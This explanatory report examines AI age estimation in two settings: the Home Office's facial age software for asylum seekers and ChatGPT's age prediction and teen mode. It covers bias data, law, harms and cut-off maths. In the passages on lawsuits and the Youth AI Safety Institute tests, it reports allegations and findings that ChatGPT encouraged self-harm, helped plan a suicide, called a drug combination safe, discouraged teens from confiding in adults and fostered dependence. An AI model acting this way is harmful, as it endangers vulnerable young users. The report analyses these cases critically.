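Lighthouse Reports broke down NIST's results for Cognitec, the Home Office's supplier, by region of birth. Across NIST's four sets of photographs, the software estimated that more than half of West African 16-year-olds were 18 or over, compared with less than a quarter of Eastern European ones. The Home Office's leaked test, which may have involved another supplier's software, also found larger errors for Sub-Saharan Africans. The average error for males was double that of other groups, and for girls under 18 it was 4.6 years, enough to class a 14-year-old as an adult if it were an overestimate.

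People from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group whose ages the Home Office assessed in 2025, while Europeans made up less than 2%. The contrast with Eastern Europeans therefore shows how uneven the software is, but it shows little about how errors would divide among the people officers see. Regional averages may not describe those people well, because NIST groups Afghanistan with India and Bangladesh as South Asia, and its country lists include neither Eritrea nor any country in the Middle East.

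Hanaoka and colleagues give rates for 17-year-olds by both sex and region, using NIST's better-quality application photographs. The table shows the share of these teenagers that three programs estimated to be at least 25.

| Program (August 2025) | East African girls | East African boys | East European girls | East European boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 8% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Yoti | 11% | 1.2% | 5% | 0.6% |
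| Dermalog | 11% | 7% | 31% | 6% |

Cognitec's overall rate for 17-year-olds at this cut-off was 2.7%, so an East African girl's risk was about three times the average. The samples are small, and the 8% has a margin of about three points either way. The pattern also depends on the program. With Dermalog's, East European girls fared far worse than East African girls. But most programs shared some tendencies. Among 17-year-old boys from six regions, West Africans had the highest rate in 23 of the 33 programs. Thirty of the 33 passed girls aged 14 to 17 more often than boys, although part of that difference may come from the mix of ages in the photographs.

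The sex gap can change direction with the type of photograph. Lighthouse Reports found that Cognitec's software was more likely to mistake 16-year-old boys than girls of that age for adults in border photographs, but the reverse was true in application photographs. The Home Office therefore could not correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount from every girl's estimate.

Average error is a limited guide to who is harmed. *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (2025) reports a higher average error for women than for men in every ethnic group except Asians, but that doesn't show whether the software estimated the women's ages too high or too low. Athar and colleagues argue that a gap of 0.3 years between the sexes does not itself show harm, and that testers should compare how often each group is wrongly rejected or sent for a manual check.

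NIST's 2025 figures partly support Cognitec's defence that its bias is low for software of similar accuracy. NIST measures inequality between groups with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has the same error rate and rises as the rates diverge. For 17-year-old boys, Cognitec's coefficient was 0.53, lower than those of both versions from its French rival Idemia (0.58 and 0.75). Across both sexes and three regions, Cognitec's was 0.74, higher than Idemia's 0.59 and 0.65.

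### Skin, disability and missing photographs

NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and doesn't measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues give technical reasons for this, and note that a program may respond to many other features, such as cheekbones, eyebrows and jaw shape. The evidence on skin tone is mostly expert testimony. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), an organisation that certifies age checks said the software performs less well on darker skin in low light. An academic added that more training photographs alone might not solve this.

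The same study reports that one supplier admitted its software performs poorly on people with Down syndrome and other conditions that affect the face. The supplier blamed a shortage of such faces in the training data but gave no error rates, so the size of these gaps is unknown. Four of the first six programs in NIST's evaluation made larger errors when people wore glasses. People took their glasses off for the application photographs, so the results on those photographs don't include this effect.

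Training data is the usual explanation for uneven performance. A survey cited by the department found that 80% of the people in research databases with ethnic labels were white. Suppliers and academics also told the department that the available collections of children's faces cover only tens or hundreds of children. *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (2025) adds a second cause, the physical design of the systems, and concludes that governments should not allow these systems until developers have dealt with such problems. It relies largely on evidence from similar technologies.

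The shortage is partly due to cost. One participant in the department's study estimated that a representative test set would need at least 15,000 people at about £50 each, or £750,000. The Home Office's contract with Cognitec is worth £322,000, according to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*. Buyers could use a representative test set to see which groups the software fails, though it would not by itself make the software fairer.

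Software misjudges some people's ages repeatedly, whatever group they belong to. All six programs that NIST first tested on the artist Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits overestimated his age, typically by around five years and often throughout the period the photographs cover. Someone who looks unusually young or old to the software can expect the same mistake on the next attempt.

### How a gap can shrink and widen at once

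A higher challenge age protects children in every group, but Lighthouse Reports found that it can make the remaining errors more unequal. With a challenge age of 18, Cognitec's software was more than twice as likely to mistake a West African 16-year-old for an adult as an Eastern European one, and with a challenge age of 24 it was more than ten times as likely.

A constant difference of two years between the groups is enough to produce this. Suppose the software's estimates for 16-year-olds form a bell curve in each group, with an average of 18.5 in one and 16.5 in the other. Both curves have a standard deviation of 2.5 years, meaning that about two thirds of estimates fall within 2.5 years of the group's average. At a cut-off of 18, the software classifies 579 of every 1,000 children in the first group as adults and 274 in the second, a ratio of about 2 to 1. At a cut-off of 24, the figures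 are 14 and 1.4 per 1,000. The ratio rises to 10 to 1, while the difference between the groups falls from 305 children per 1,000 to 13. These numbers are invented, because Lighthouse Reports gives only the ratio at 24, but they show how both of its findings can be true.

Real programs don't all behave like this. The table uses Hanaoka and colleagues' figures for children aged 14 to 17 whom two programs misclassified as adults. The programs are the earliest Yoti version in the test and one from Jumio, an identity-checking company.

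| Program and cut-off | Girls | Boys | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoti, 25 | 9.0% | 1.2% | 7.8 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Yoti, 28 | 3.2% | 0.3% | 2.9 | about 11 to 1 |
| Jumio, 25 | 8.8% | 2.1% | 6.7 | 4 to 1 |
| Jumio, 28 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 1.7 | 3 to 1 |

For both programs, the higher cut-off reduces errors for girls and boys and narrows the gap between them in percentage points. The ratio between their error rates rises for Yoti and falls for Jumio.

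The difference in percentage points matters most to someone who wants fewer children in adult accommodation, because it shows how many more children in every 100 the software would misjudge in one group than in the other. The ratio matters to someone who objects that the remaining mistakes fall on one group. In the bell-curve example, if the two groups were the same size, West African children would make up 68% of the misjudged children at a cut-off of 18 and 91% at 24. Choosing 24 instead of 18 would protect far more West African children, but the Home Office would still have to explain why nearly all the children it misjudged were West African.

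Equal error rates don't guarantee good treatment either. Of the 33 programs, Dermalog's had the most equal error rates for 17-year-old boys, with a Gini coefficient of 0.14. At a cut-off of 25, it passed between 5% and 9% of the boys from every region, whereas Cognitec's passed at most 4%. West African boys did no better with Dermalog's program (5%) than with Cognitec's (4%), and boys from elsewhere did worse.

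The disadvantage probably reverses for adults. If a program overestimates the ages of West Africans, young West African adults will get past an age check more easily, and Eastern Europeans of the same age will more often have to show a document. The same error could let more West African children through a selfie check on an AI service.

### What officers and social workers see

The software should be compared with the people it would assist, who also judge some faces better than others. In a 2001 experiment, Hédwige Dehon and Serge Brédart found that white participants estimated the ages of white faces more accurately than those of African faces. In 2014, Phillip Goff and colleagues reported that American students overestimated the ages of Black boys by about four and a half years when told that the boys were suspected of a serious crime. That is close to the 4.6 years in the Home Office's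 leaked test, but the figures can't show whether the students or the software did worse, because only the students were told of an accusation. Neither experiment tested British border officers or social workers. The Home Office's headline reversal rate of 17% doesn't show whether their errors vary by nationality, because it covers all nationalities together.

The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium warns that undernutrition, illness, chronic stress and dangerous journeys can affect young people's growth and appearance, according to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*. The consortium made this point about software, but it applies equally to an officer who judges age by appearance. The error could be in either direction, since stress may make a face look older, while undernutrition may leave a 19-year-old small enough to pass for 16.

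Social workers consider more than a person's face, but their other evidence also depends on culture and experience. For example, they consider whether someone can look after themselves. A 16-year-old who has worked, cooked and crossed several borders alone may seem more capable than a British 19-year-old living with parents. An assessor who ignored the journey could mistake its effects for signs of being older. This risk is plausible, but there is no measured rate for it.

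The software could correct such errors only if it did not make the same ones. A representative of Humans for Rights Network, a charity, said that officials already "adultify" many children and want the software to back up those decisions, according to Biometric Update. Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement. If officers and software both overestimate the ages of African teenagers, an officer who is unsure about a Sudanese 16-year-old would often receive an estimate that supports the wrong decision. The Home Office could test for this by having officers and the software estimate the ages of the same teenagers, whose dates of birth are known, and counting the mistakes they share.

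### Which adults might a chatbot take for children?

The best evidence about AI services concerns adults who talk about children's lives. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on invented conversations, a model wrongly flagged far fewer adults when it was given extra rules, including one to establish whom each clue was about. Parents and teachers seem most likely to benefit from that rule, but the study did not report separate rates for them.

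We can only conjecture about other groups. An adult taking school exams late would ask about the same subjects as a teenager and might be busy at the same hours. Night-shift workers and people too ill to work could have unusual patterns of use. Adults with learning disabilities may write simply or enjoy television made for children. ChatGPT's age prediction uses topics and hours of activity, so all of these could plausibly affect its results.

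Age checks could judge second-language writers to be younger or older than they are. Short sentences and a small vocabulary might make an adult seem young. But the models in Lee's experiment often attributed a 17-year-old's formal paragraph to an adult, and people who learn a language from textbooks often write formally. Three texts are too few to settle the question, and a proper test would need second-language writers of known age.

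### Who can't use the fallback?

An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly places in teen mode can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document, so the lasting burden falls on people for whom neither works. Lueks and colleagues consider face estimation more inclusive than document checks, but warn of possible bias by sex, skin colour and facial deformity. ChatGPT might take an adult with Down syndrome for a teenager because of the topics they discuss, and the selfie check might then misjudge their age, leaving a document as the only way to correct the error.

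Not everyone has an identity document. Britain has no national identity system, and passport ownership is "far from universal", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department suggests CitizenCard, a cheap photo card endorsed by the Home Office, as one remedy. In the United States, about 9% of adults have no valid driving licence, according to Educated Guesswork. Where a service asks for both a document and a live selfie, as Persona may for ChatGPT in Italy, a user without a document or without a camera cannot complete the check.

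In NIST's tests, most age-estimation programs returned an estimate for practically every photograph, even those from the border webcams. The main exception was Jumio's, which returned no estimate for 4.3% of the border images. A person whose face the software reads badly will therefore usually get a wrong age, with no message suggesting another method.

When a group faces both less accurate software and poorer access to documents, the two disadvantages multiply. Suppose a selfie check takes 20% of the adults in one group for children and 5% in another, and that 20% of the first group and 5% of the second have no accepted document. If the two problems are independent, 40 of every 1,000 adults in the first group would be taken for children and have no accepted document to correct the error, compared with 2.5 in the second. The first group would be four times as likely to have each problem and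 16 times as likely to have both. The real figures are unknown. The department found little evidence of how often errors keep adults out of services or expose children to harmful material.

### Discrimination and data protection law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which happens when a rule applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if whoever applies it can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act covers companies that serve the public as well as public bodies, and requires them to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. It doesn't protect under-18s from age discrimination by services, so a 16-year-old can't use it to object to being put in teen mode because of their age.

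If the Home Office gave weight to any estimate of 18 or over, a West African 16-year-old could rely on the 2-to-1 ratio to show a disadvantage. The department would reply that it has a legitimate aim in keeping adults out of children's accommodation. The question would then be whether the policy was proportionate, and whether a higher cut-off, another program or no software at all would achieve the aim with less harm. The number of children affected would matter here as well as the ratio. Immigration law complicates the claim, because ministers can authorise officials to treat people differently by nationality or by ethnic or national origin, though not by colour. NIST groups its figures by region of birth, which is closer to the exempt categories than to colour.

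Public bodies must also consider equality before they act. POST cites a 2020 ruling that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The Home Office is better placed on this point because its leaked report shows that it did look for bias. But it found some, and will have to justify what it does next. The impact assessments that Foxglove wants the department to publish ought to set out that justification.

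A photograph of a face is personal data, so data protection law applies. According to POST, facial age estimation generally falls outside the stricter rules for biometric data because it doesn't identify anyone. Organisations must still use the data fairly and assess the risks beforehand. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has warned that age estimation risks unfairness and discrimination without proper testing, representative data and a way for users to challenge decisions. The law requires personal data to be accurate. A wrong estimate doesn't automatically breach that duty if it is recorded as an estimate, but "under 18" stored as a plain fact about an adult would be harder to defend.

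These duties have rarely been tested on age checks. POST says that the courts have not applied the principles on privacy and free expression to facial age estimation, and that the Equality Act "may also apply" where the software works less well for certain groups. When Ofcom recommends age checks, it must consider whether they are free from bias, and it must report on how services have used them.

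The closest ruling on age at the border concerned officers' judgement. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the policy of treating someone as an adult based on appearance and demeanour, as Jha explains, and held that people should deal with mistakes by challenging individual decisions. That ruling may not decide a discrimination claim, because it addressed the risk of error in general, not why errors fall more heavily on one group.

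## What harm does each kind of error do?

The worst documented harm comes from treating a migrant child as an adult. This error has put teenagers in rooms with adult strangers, in immigration detention and, in some cases, in adult prisons for months. A teenager whom a chatbot mistakes for an adult usually loses much less, partly because the protections for teenagers don't work very well. Mistaking an adult for a child rarely hurts the adult much in either setting. The main risks are to children living with an adult migrant wrongly placed with them, and to the privacy of a chatbot user who has to prove their age.

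| Setting | Child treated as adult | Adult treated as child |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum system | Shared rooms, detention or prison among adults, for weeks or months. Lost care and schooling are hard to make up. | Possible danger to children in care, and the cost of a place there. Can last until the person's supposed 18th birthday. |
| AI chatbot | Weaker protections and no parental alerts, until the service notices. Families and states allege severe harm in a few cases. | Restricted answers until the user shows a selfie or a document. Nobody can take back a leaked passport scan. |

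### A child among adult asylum seekers

Children whom border officers take for adults often end up in asylum hotels. In the Refugee Council's *Forced Adulthood* (2024), one of them, a 16-year-old Afghan who had spent about two months in a hotel, says he is living alone among adults, has no money and wants to go to school. Dorling reports that children as young as 14 have had to share rooms with unrelated adults, with no safeguards. Home Office statistics show how many of these children social workers later recognise as under 18 (at least 326 from the second half of 2025), but not what happened to them in the meantime.

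Two months matter a great deal to someone who is nearly 18. In England, councils normally have to support young people after they leave care, sometimes until they are 25, only if they spent at least 13 weeks in care, including some time at 16 or 17. A boy who arrives four months before his 18th birthday and spends two of those months in a hotel has less than nine weeks left to spend in care. Even if social workers then accept his age, he may miss out on years of support unless the council makes an exception.

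Detention is a harsher outcome. Britain has detained at least 141 young people with disputed ages under its "one in, one out" agreement with France, which began in August 2025, according to a count by the Jesuit Refugee Service UK and Humans for Rights Network reported by EIN. Some of the 141 are probably adults. In an earlier count of disputes under the scheme, 31% had ended with a finding that the person was a child.

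In June 2026 an MP asked how many children had their ages confirmed after being detained. The minister, Alex Norris, gave no number but said that unaccompanied children are not subject to the agreement and that nobody goes to France while their age is in dispute (Parallel Parliament). These rules protect only people whom officials recognise as children or whose dispute is still open. Dorling says that some wrongly classified children have gone to France. Both accounts could be accurate if officials had treated those disputes as closed.

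The Home Office's *Interim operational instruction 07/2026* (September 2026) sets out how staff must look after people who dispute their age in removal centres. Staff must report the claim within two hours, and a manager must assess the person's welfare within three. If the manager can't do this in time, the person must have a single room and may join activities only under supervision. Otherwise, the assessment determines whether they get a single room. Managers must review the care plan every 72 hours. These precautions are sensible, but they start only when the person claims to be a child or a member of staff doubts their age, and they apply only in removal centres, so they don't protect a 16-year-old in a hotel or prison.

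The most serious recorded harm from mistaking a child for an adult is imprisonment. Humans for Rights Network has identified at least 23 minors Britain has prosecuted as adults for immigration offences since June 2022, according to openDemocracy. All were Black Africans, most of them Sudanese or South Sudanese. Some children charged with steering a boat did so because smugglers beat or threatened them, or because they couldn't pay the fare. Arab News, citing the Observer, reports in *UK places migrant children in adult prison with sex offenders, report claims* that the same charity traced 14 unaccompanied children to Elmley, an adult prison that also holds sex offenders. One was reportedly 14 and spent seven months there.

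The two counts probably overlap, and both come from the charity's casework, so they are minimum numbers, not rates. The University of Oxford's *I told them the truth*, which covers February 2024 to April 2025, gives them some support. It found that prosecutions of children as adults had continued. One of the eight former prisoners interviewed was under 18 when he went to an adult prison. The researchers also found that at least 556 people of all ages had faced charges of illegal arrival (EIN). Quashing a wrong conviction does not undo the seven months already spent in prison.

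A correct decision doesn't always keep a child out of detention. The Australian Human Rights Commission visited 15 Indonesian boys, aged 11 to 17, who had arrived as crew on boats carrying asylum seekers. The authorities knew the boys were minors, but held them without charge in a facility for children for three to eight months. The Commission then heard concerns that Australia had prosecuted other Indonesian boys as adults and was holding them in adult prisons.

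### An adult in children's care

The government argues on safeguarding grounds that adults who pass for children end up in foster homes, classrooms and shared houses with real children. The carers have planned for a child, and the other children have no say in who joins them. An adult may be stronger and more experienced than the children, and may find it easy to intimidate or exploit them. Norris defends quick border decisions partly as a way to send people who are clearly adults or clearly children to the right system from the start.

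The best-known British case is that of Lawangeen Abdulrahimzai, an Afghan who told officials in 2019 that he was 14. He lived with a foster carer and went to school. In 2022 he murdered Thomas Roberts, a young man he had met by chance in Bournemouth. He turned out to have been about 18 on arrival and to have already killed two people in Serbia. This was a catastrophic failure, but missing the killings was more dangerous than missing his age. One case also can't show how often adults wrongly placed as children harm anyone, and the Home Office's age statistics don't cover what happens after a placement.

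The safeguarding argument applies to both errors. Placing an adult in a house with three children creates three pairs of a child and an adult stranger, as does placing a child in a room with three adults. If each pair carried the same risk, the two errors would be equally dangerous in this respect. But children's placements have carers and social workers who may notice something wrong, while the adults in an asylum hotel have no duty to look after a teenager who shares their room. A child wrongly placed with adults may also lose their schooling, care and liberty.

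The harm also depends on how far the person is from 18. A 19-year-old living with 17-year-olds is not very different from an older pupil in the last year of school. A 28-year-old living with 14-year-olds is a serious danger sign, though a carer is more likely to notice the mistake.

The extra cost of wrongly placing an adult in care depends on where the adult would otherwise have lived. In 2024–25 the Home Office paid councils up to £143 a night for each unaccompanied child, or about £52,000 a year. Britain's National Audit Office put the average cost of an asylum hotel that year at about £145 a night, and that of other asylum housing at about £14. An adult wrongly placed in care therefore cost the government about the same as one in a hotel, but up to £47,000 a year more than one in other asylum housing. Someone whom officials accept as 16 may stay in care for two years and then qualify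 for support as a care leaver. The adult also takes a foster placement or school place that a child could have used.

### A teenager in the adult version of a chatbot

A 15-year-old whom ChatGPT classifies as an adult gets none of teen mode's protections. The most serious claims about the harm that can follow come from lawsuits, and no court has yet tested most of them.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive trade practices and a public nuisance. The state claims that ChatGPT imitates friendship in ways that make teenagers dependent, has encouraged some to harm themselves, and collects their data without parental oversight. It also claims that tens of thousands of users in Florida are under 13, and that the free version has no age check.

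Florida is right that OpenAI generally doesn't verify users' ages at sign-up, but the last claim is too strong if it means that OpenAI does nothing to identify children. The company was already predicting users' ages by then and pointed to this in its reply to the suit, as Gold reports in *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children*.

Florida's most serious example of harm to a minor is Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 at the age of 16. Florida repeats allegations from a lawsuit over his death that ChatGPT helped him plan it, wrote a note for him, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. If the allegations are true, a chatbot without adequate protections can contribute to a minor's suicide. But the case doesn't show what harm a wrong age classification does. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after Adam's death,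 and age prediction later, so recognising that he was 16 would not have triggered either.

Age prediction might not have helped in another of Florida's cases. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine two drugs, according to his parents' lawsuit. A press report that Florida cites calls him a college student. If he was already 18, even a perfect age check would have left him in the adult version.

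Florida cites a Florida Atlantic University study in which 13% of teenagers who used chatbots had come across suicidal messages, and 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. The figures are self-reported and don't separate ChatGPT from other chatbots. Florida also cites a four-week MIT study in which people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. That link could go in either direction, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

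Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states are seeking penalties, damages and court orders that would force OpenAI to change the chatbot (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

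OpenAI replied that it already has protections for teenagers, that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. The average would still be under 15 minutes if 95% of them spent nine minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5% spent two hours. Of the 100 million weekly users under 18 reported in March, that 5% would be five million children.

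In September a federal judge sent the Florida case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling decided which court should hear the case, not whether the allegations are true. Later that month, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida asked for a temporary order to keep minors off ChatGPT altogether.

### How much does teen mode protect?

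The best test of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the charity Common Sense Media. It published the results on 7 October 2026 and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. The institute gets some of its funding from makers of the products it evaluates, but says it keeps full editorial control. Florida relies on the same charity's surveys in its complaint, so the test and the lawsuit are not fully independent of each other.

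Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August and half afterwards. To try to get the software to identify a user as a child, they also used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. Constantin reports that none of the accounts moved into teen mode, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Repeatedly saying "I'm 13" is about the clearest evidence of age a user can give in a conversation. Still, seven days may be too short for software that relies on account history, and a handful of accounts is too few to estimate an error rate.

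The institute also tested accounts registered to teenagers. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of its mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of responses that... | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the user to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
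| gave any of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Hotline referrals for depression fell from 63% to 3%, while those for drugs and alcohol rose from 4% to 58%. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the new teen features did not necessarily cause these shifts.

Parental alerts were the clearest failure. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to a parent's account and described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert. In the wider tests, four alerts arrived, all for accounts with weeks of conversations about such topics. OpenAI then told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. According to Constantin, some of the accounts that triggered no alert had been linked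 for longer.

Some other protections held. ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role play, both before and after the launch. It generally didn't give instructions for self-harm, and it refused to help a supposed 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. It was less consistent about violence, sometimes refusing a scene and then writing it anyway. It also kept talking like a friend. When a tester mentioned friends who thought she used it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) argues that parents may trust these protections more than they should.

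The results affect how to judge the harm of classifying a teenager as an adult. That harm is the difference between what happens in the adult version and what would have happened in teen mode. The institute did not run its crisis prompts on adult accounts, so the difference is unknown.

Suppose teenagers send 1,000 messages that call for a crisis resource, and the software misclassifies 12% of the senders as adults, the error rate reported in March. Assume that teen mode fails to offer a resource 26% of the time, as in the institute's test, and that the adult version fails 40% of the time, an invented figure.

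| Situation | Failures in teen mode | Failures in the adult version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 229 | 48 | 277 |
| Perfect age prediction | 260 | 0 | 260 |
| Same age prediction, but teen mode fails only 5% of the time | 44 | 48 | 92 |

Perfect age prediction would prevent 17 failures, while raising teen mode to the institute's 95% standard would prevent 185. Even if the adult version failed every time, perfect age prediction would prevent only 89. The institute wrote its prompts to probe weaknesses, so real failure rates may be lower. On these figures, though, OpenAI would help more teenagers in crisis by improving teen mode than by improving age prediction.

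The calculation is different for sexual role play, because the protection against it works. A 14-year-old in the adult version loses all of that protection, and how much this matters depends on what the adult version allows. If OpenAI revives its postponed adult mode, missing a child will do more harm.

### An adult in teen mode

An adult wrongly put in teen mode mainly gets less frank answers. Judging by tests on teenage accounts, ChatGPT would refuse to write erotic fiction and might water down a novelist's violent scene. In the tests it refused to give a minimum calorie intake, which is sensible for a 13-year-old with an eating disorder but unhelpful for an adult preparing for surgery. It gave reasonable answers about puberty, family conflict and coming out, so adults would probably still get most ordinary health information. Apart from subscribers' complaints, there is little evidence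 of how often the restrictions get in adults' way. Adults in teen mode also see no advertisements, which is a benefit.

The restriction is usually easy to lift, but doing so means giving up some privacy, because the appeal goes through Persona and requires a selfie or an identity document. Someone who doesn't want to hand over either has to accept the restrictions or leave. According to Proton, which sells a rival chatbot that doesn't estimate age, OpenAI says that it doesn't receive the selfie or document itself and that Persona deletes the images within seven days.

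Users have reason to be wary of submitting identity documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a company that handled its customer support. Discord had collected the images from people appealing against a decision about their age, who faced the same choice as an adult stuck in teen mode. Complying put images of their passports and driving licences at risk, and although they can replace the documents, they cannot change the face or date of birth shown on them.

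Prompt deletion considerably limits the damage from a breach. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly flags 1% of 700 million adults in a year, and half of these seven million people upload an image. If the uploads are spread evenly and Persona deletes each one after seven days, it holds about 67,000 at any time, close to the number in the Discord breach. If it kept everything, a thief at the end of the year would find 3.5 million. Persona's promise to delete the images therefore offers substantial protection, but only if every contractor that handles them deletes them as quickly.

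### Teenagers whom the software gets right

Being recognised as a child gets a migrant a social worker, a place to live and usually a school, whereas it mostly restricts what a teenager can get from ChatGPT, including some things that may be useful. The institute found no detectable difference between the answers given to accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. A 17-year-old who asks about sex or drugs therefore gets answers suited to a much younger child, even though the restrictions will end within a year.

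Florida has requested a complete ban on minors, and the institute recommends one until OpenAI can prove that its protections work. A ban would take more from teenagers, who would lose the homework help and also ChatGPT's advice to talk to an adult, which it gave in 94% of the crisis tests. Some would turn to a friend or a helpline instead, but others would use a chatbot with fewer protections or tell nobody. Anthropic already accepts these losses by limiting Claude to adults.

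Parental alerts can also harm the child they are meant to protect. One of the institute's invented users, Amara, was a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting the father of a real girl in Amara's position could have put her in more danger. OpenAI has said that an employee reviews each flagged conversation before an alert goes out, with a target of one hour. To prevent this harm, the employee would have to notice that the parent was a danger to the child.

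## Where should the cut-off be set?

The cut-off should depend on how much worse it is to treat a child as an adult than to treat an adult as a child. If the first error is ten times as bad, treating someone as a child does less harm on average whenever the chance that they are one is above about 9%. An easy and reliable further check lowers that figure, because it limits the harm to adults wrongly flagged as children.

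### Choosing the cheaper mistake

Let p be the probability that someone is a child, C the cost of treating a child as an adult, and A the cost of treating an adult as a child. Correct decisions cost nothing. Treating the person as an adult is a mistake only if they are a child, so its average cost over many similar cases is p × C. Treating them as a child is a mistake only if they are an adult, so its average cost is (1 − p) × A. Treating them as a child is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × A is less than p × C, which rearranges to:

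p > A ÷ (A + C)

Let A be the harm of treating an adult as a child, and C the harm of treating a child as an adult. If the two are equal, the cut-off for treating someone as a child is a 50% chance that they are one. If C is ten times A, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Suppose A is 1, C is 10 and someone has a 20% chance of being a child. Treating them as an adult does an average harm of 2, and treating them as a child does an average harm of 0.8. Treating them as a child is therefore less harmful, although they are four times as likely to be an adult.

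Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also notes that costs need not be money, and that multiplying them all by the same number changes no decision, so only the ratio of C to A matters here.

Mostad, Schmeling and Tamsen (2021), in *Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment*, worked out how to apply this rule to age assessments, using knee and tooth scans of 542 German volunteers aged 12 to 24. They note that, under guidelines on age assessment, it is more important to avoid treating children as adults than the reverse, which means a ratio above 1. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which would suggest a ratio of 10 or more. Mostad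 and colleagues assume that reasonable ratios lie between 1 and 10, and regard the choice as an ethical one.

Past decisions imply a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if nobody chose one. Sweden accepted either a fully developed knee or a fully developed wisdom tooth as a sign of adulthood. Compared with requiring both, this rule correctly classified about four more adults for each extra child it misclassified, by Mostad and Tamsen's earlier estimate. It therefore did less harm only if treating a child as an adult was less than about four times as bad as treating an adult as a child.

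The same calculation applies to the 1,885 people whom British officials first assessed as adults in the second half of 2025. If the only children among them were the 326 whom social workers had identified by April 2026, treating the whole group as adults would have done less harm than treating them all as children only if wrongly treating a child as an adult was less than 4.8 times as harmful as the reverse error. Some of the 1,885 were surely obvious adults, so it would be better to check the doubtful ones further.

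### From years to probabilities

Services usually set a cut-off in years, such as a challenge age of 25, but the rule requires a probability. Converting an age into a probability takes the error rates at each age and the mix of ages among the people checked. On NIST's better photographs, Cognitec's 2025 program estimated 2.7% of 17-year-olds and 4.4% of 18-year-olds to be 25 or over. In a group made up equally of 17- and 18-year-olds, 38% of those who passed would be children, far above the 9% cut-off. In a shop where most customers are over 30, almost everyone who passed would be an adult.

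The probability must also be accurate. A program is *calibrated* if, for example, about 9% of the accounts it gives a 9% chance of belonging to a child do belong to one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested programs that either act on their own answer or send the case for review, counting a wrong action as ten times as bad as a review. For one program, the average loss per case was 0.248 with the cut-off from the formula, slightly more than the 0.234 with a cut-off tuned on a sample of cases. When a wrong action counted as 100 times as bad as a review, tuning another program's cut-off raised its loss on new cases from 0.59 to 0.90, because the tuning relied on a handful of errors. A service that gives missed children a very heavy weight could have the same problem, since its test data would contain few of them.

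### Checking further

A service or a border officer can also look for more evidence. Suppose a further check costs k and always gives the right answer. Checking is better than treating the person as an adult when k is less than p × C, so p must be above k ÷ C. It is better than treating them as a child when k is less than (1 − p) × A, so p must be below 1 − k ÷ A. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived similar limits for doctors choosing whether to withhold treatment, test or treat.

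With C at 10 and A at 1, a check that costs 0.2 is the best option for anyone with a 2% to 80% chance of being a child. The band narrows as the check becomes more expensive:

| Cost of the check | Treat as an adult | Check further | Treat as a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.5% | 0.5% to 95% | above 95% |
| 0.2 | below 2% | 2% to 80% | above 80% |
| 0.5 | below 5% | 5% to 50% | above 50% |
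| 0.8 | below 8% | 8% to 20% | above 20% |
| 1 | below 9% | never | above 9% |

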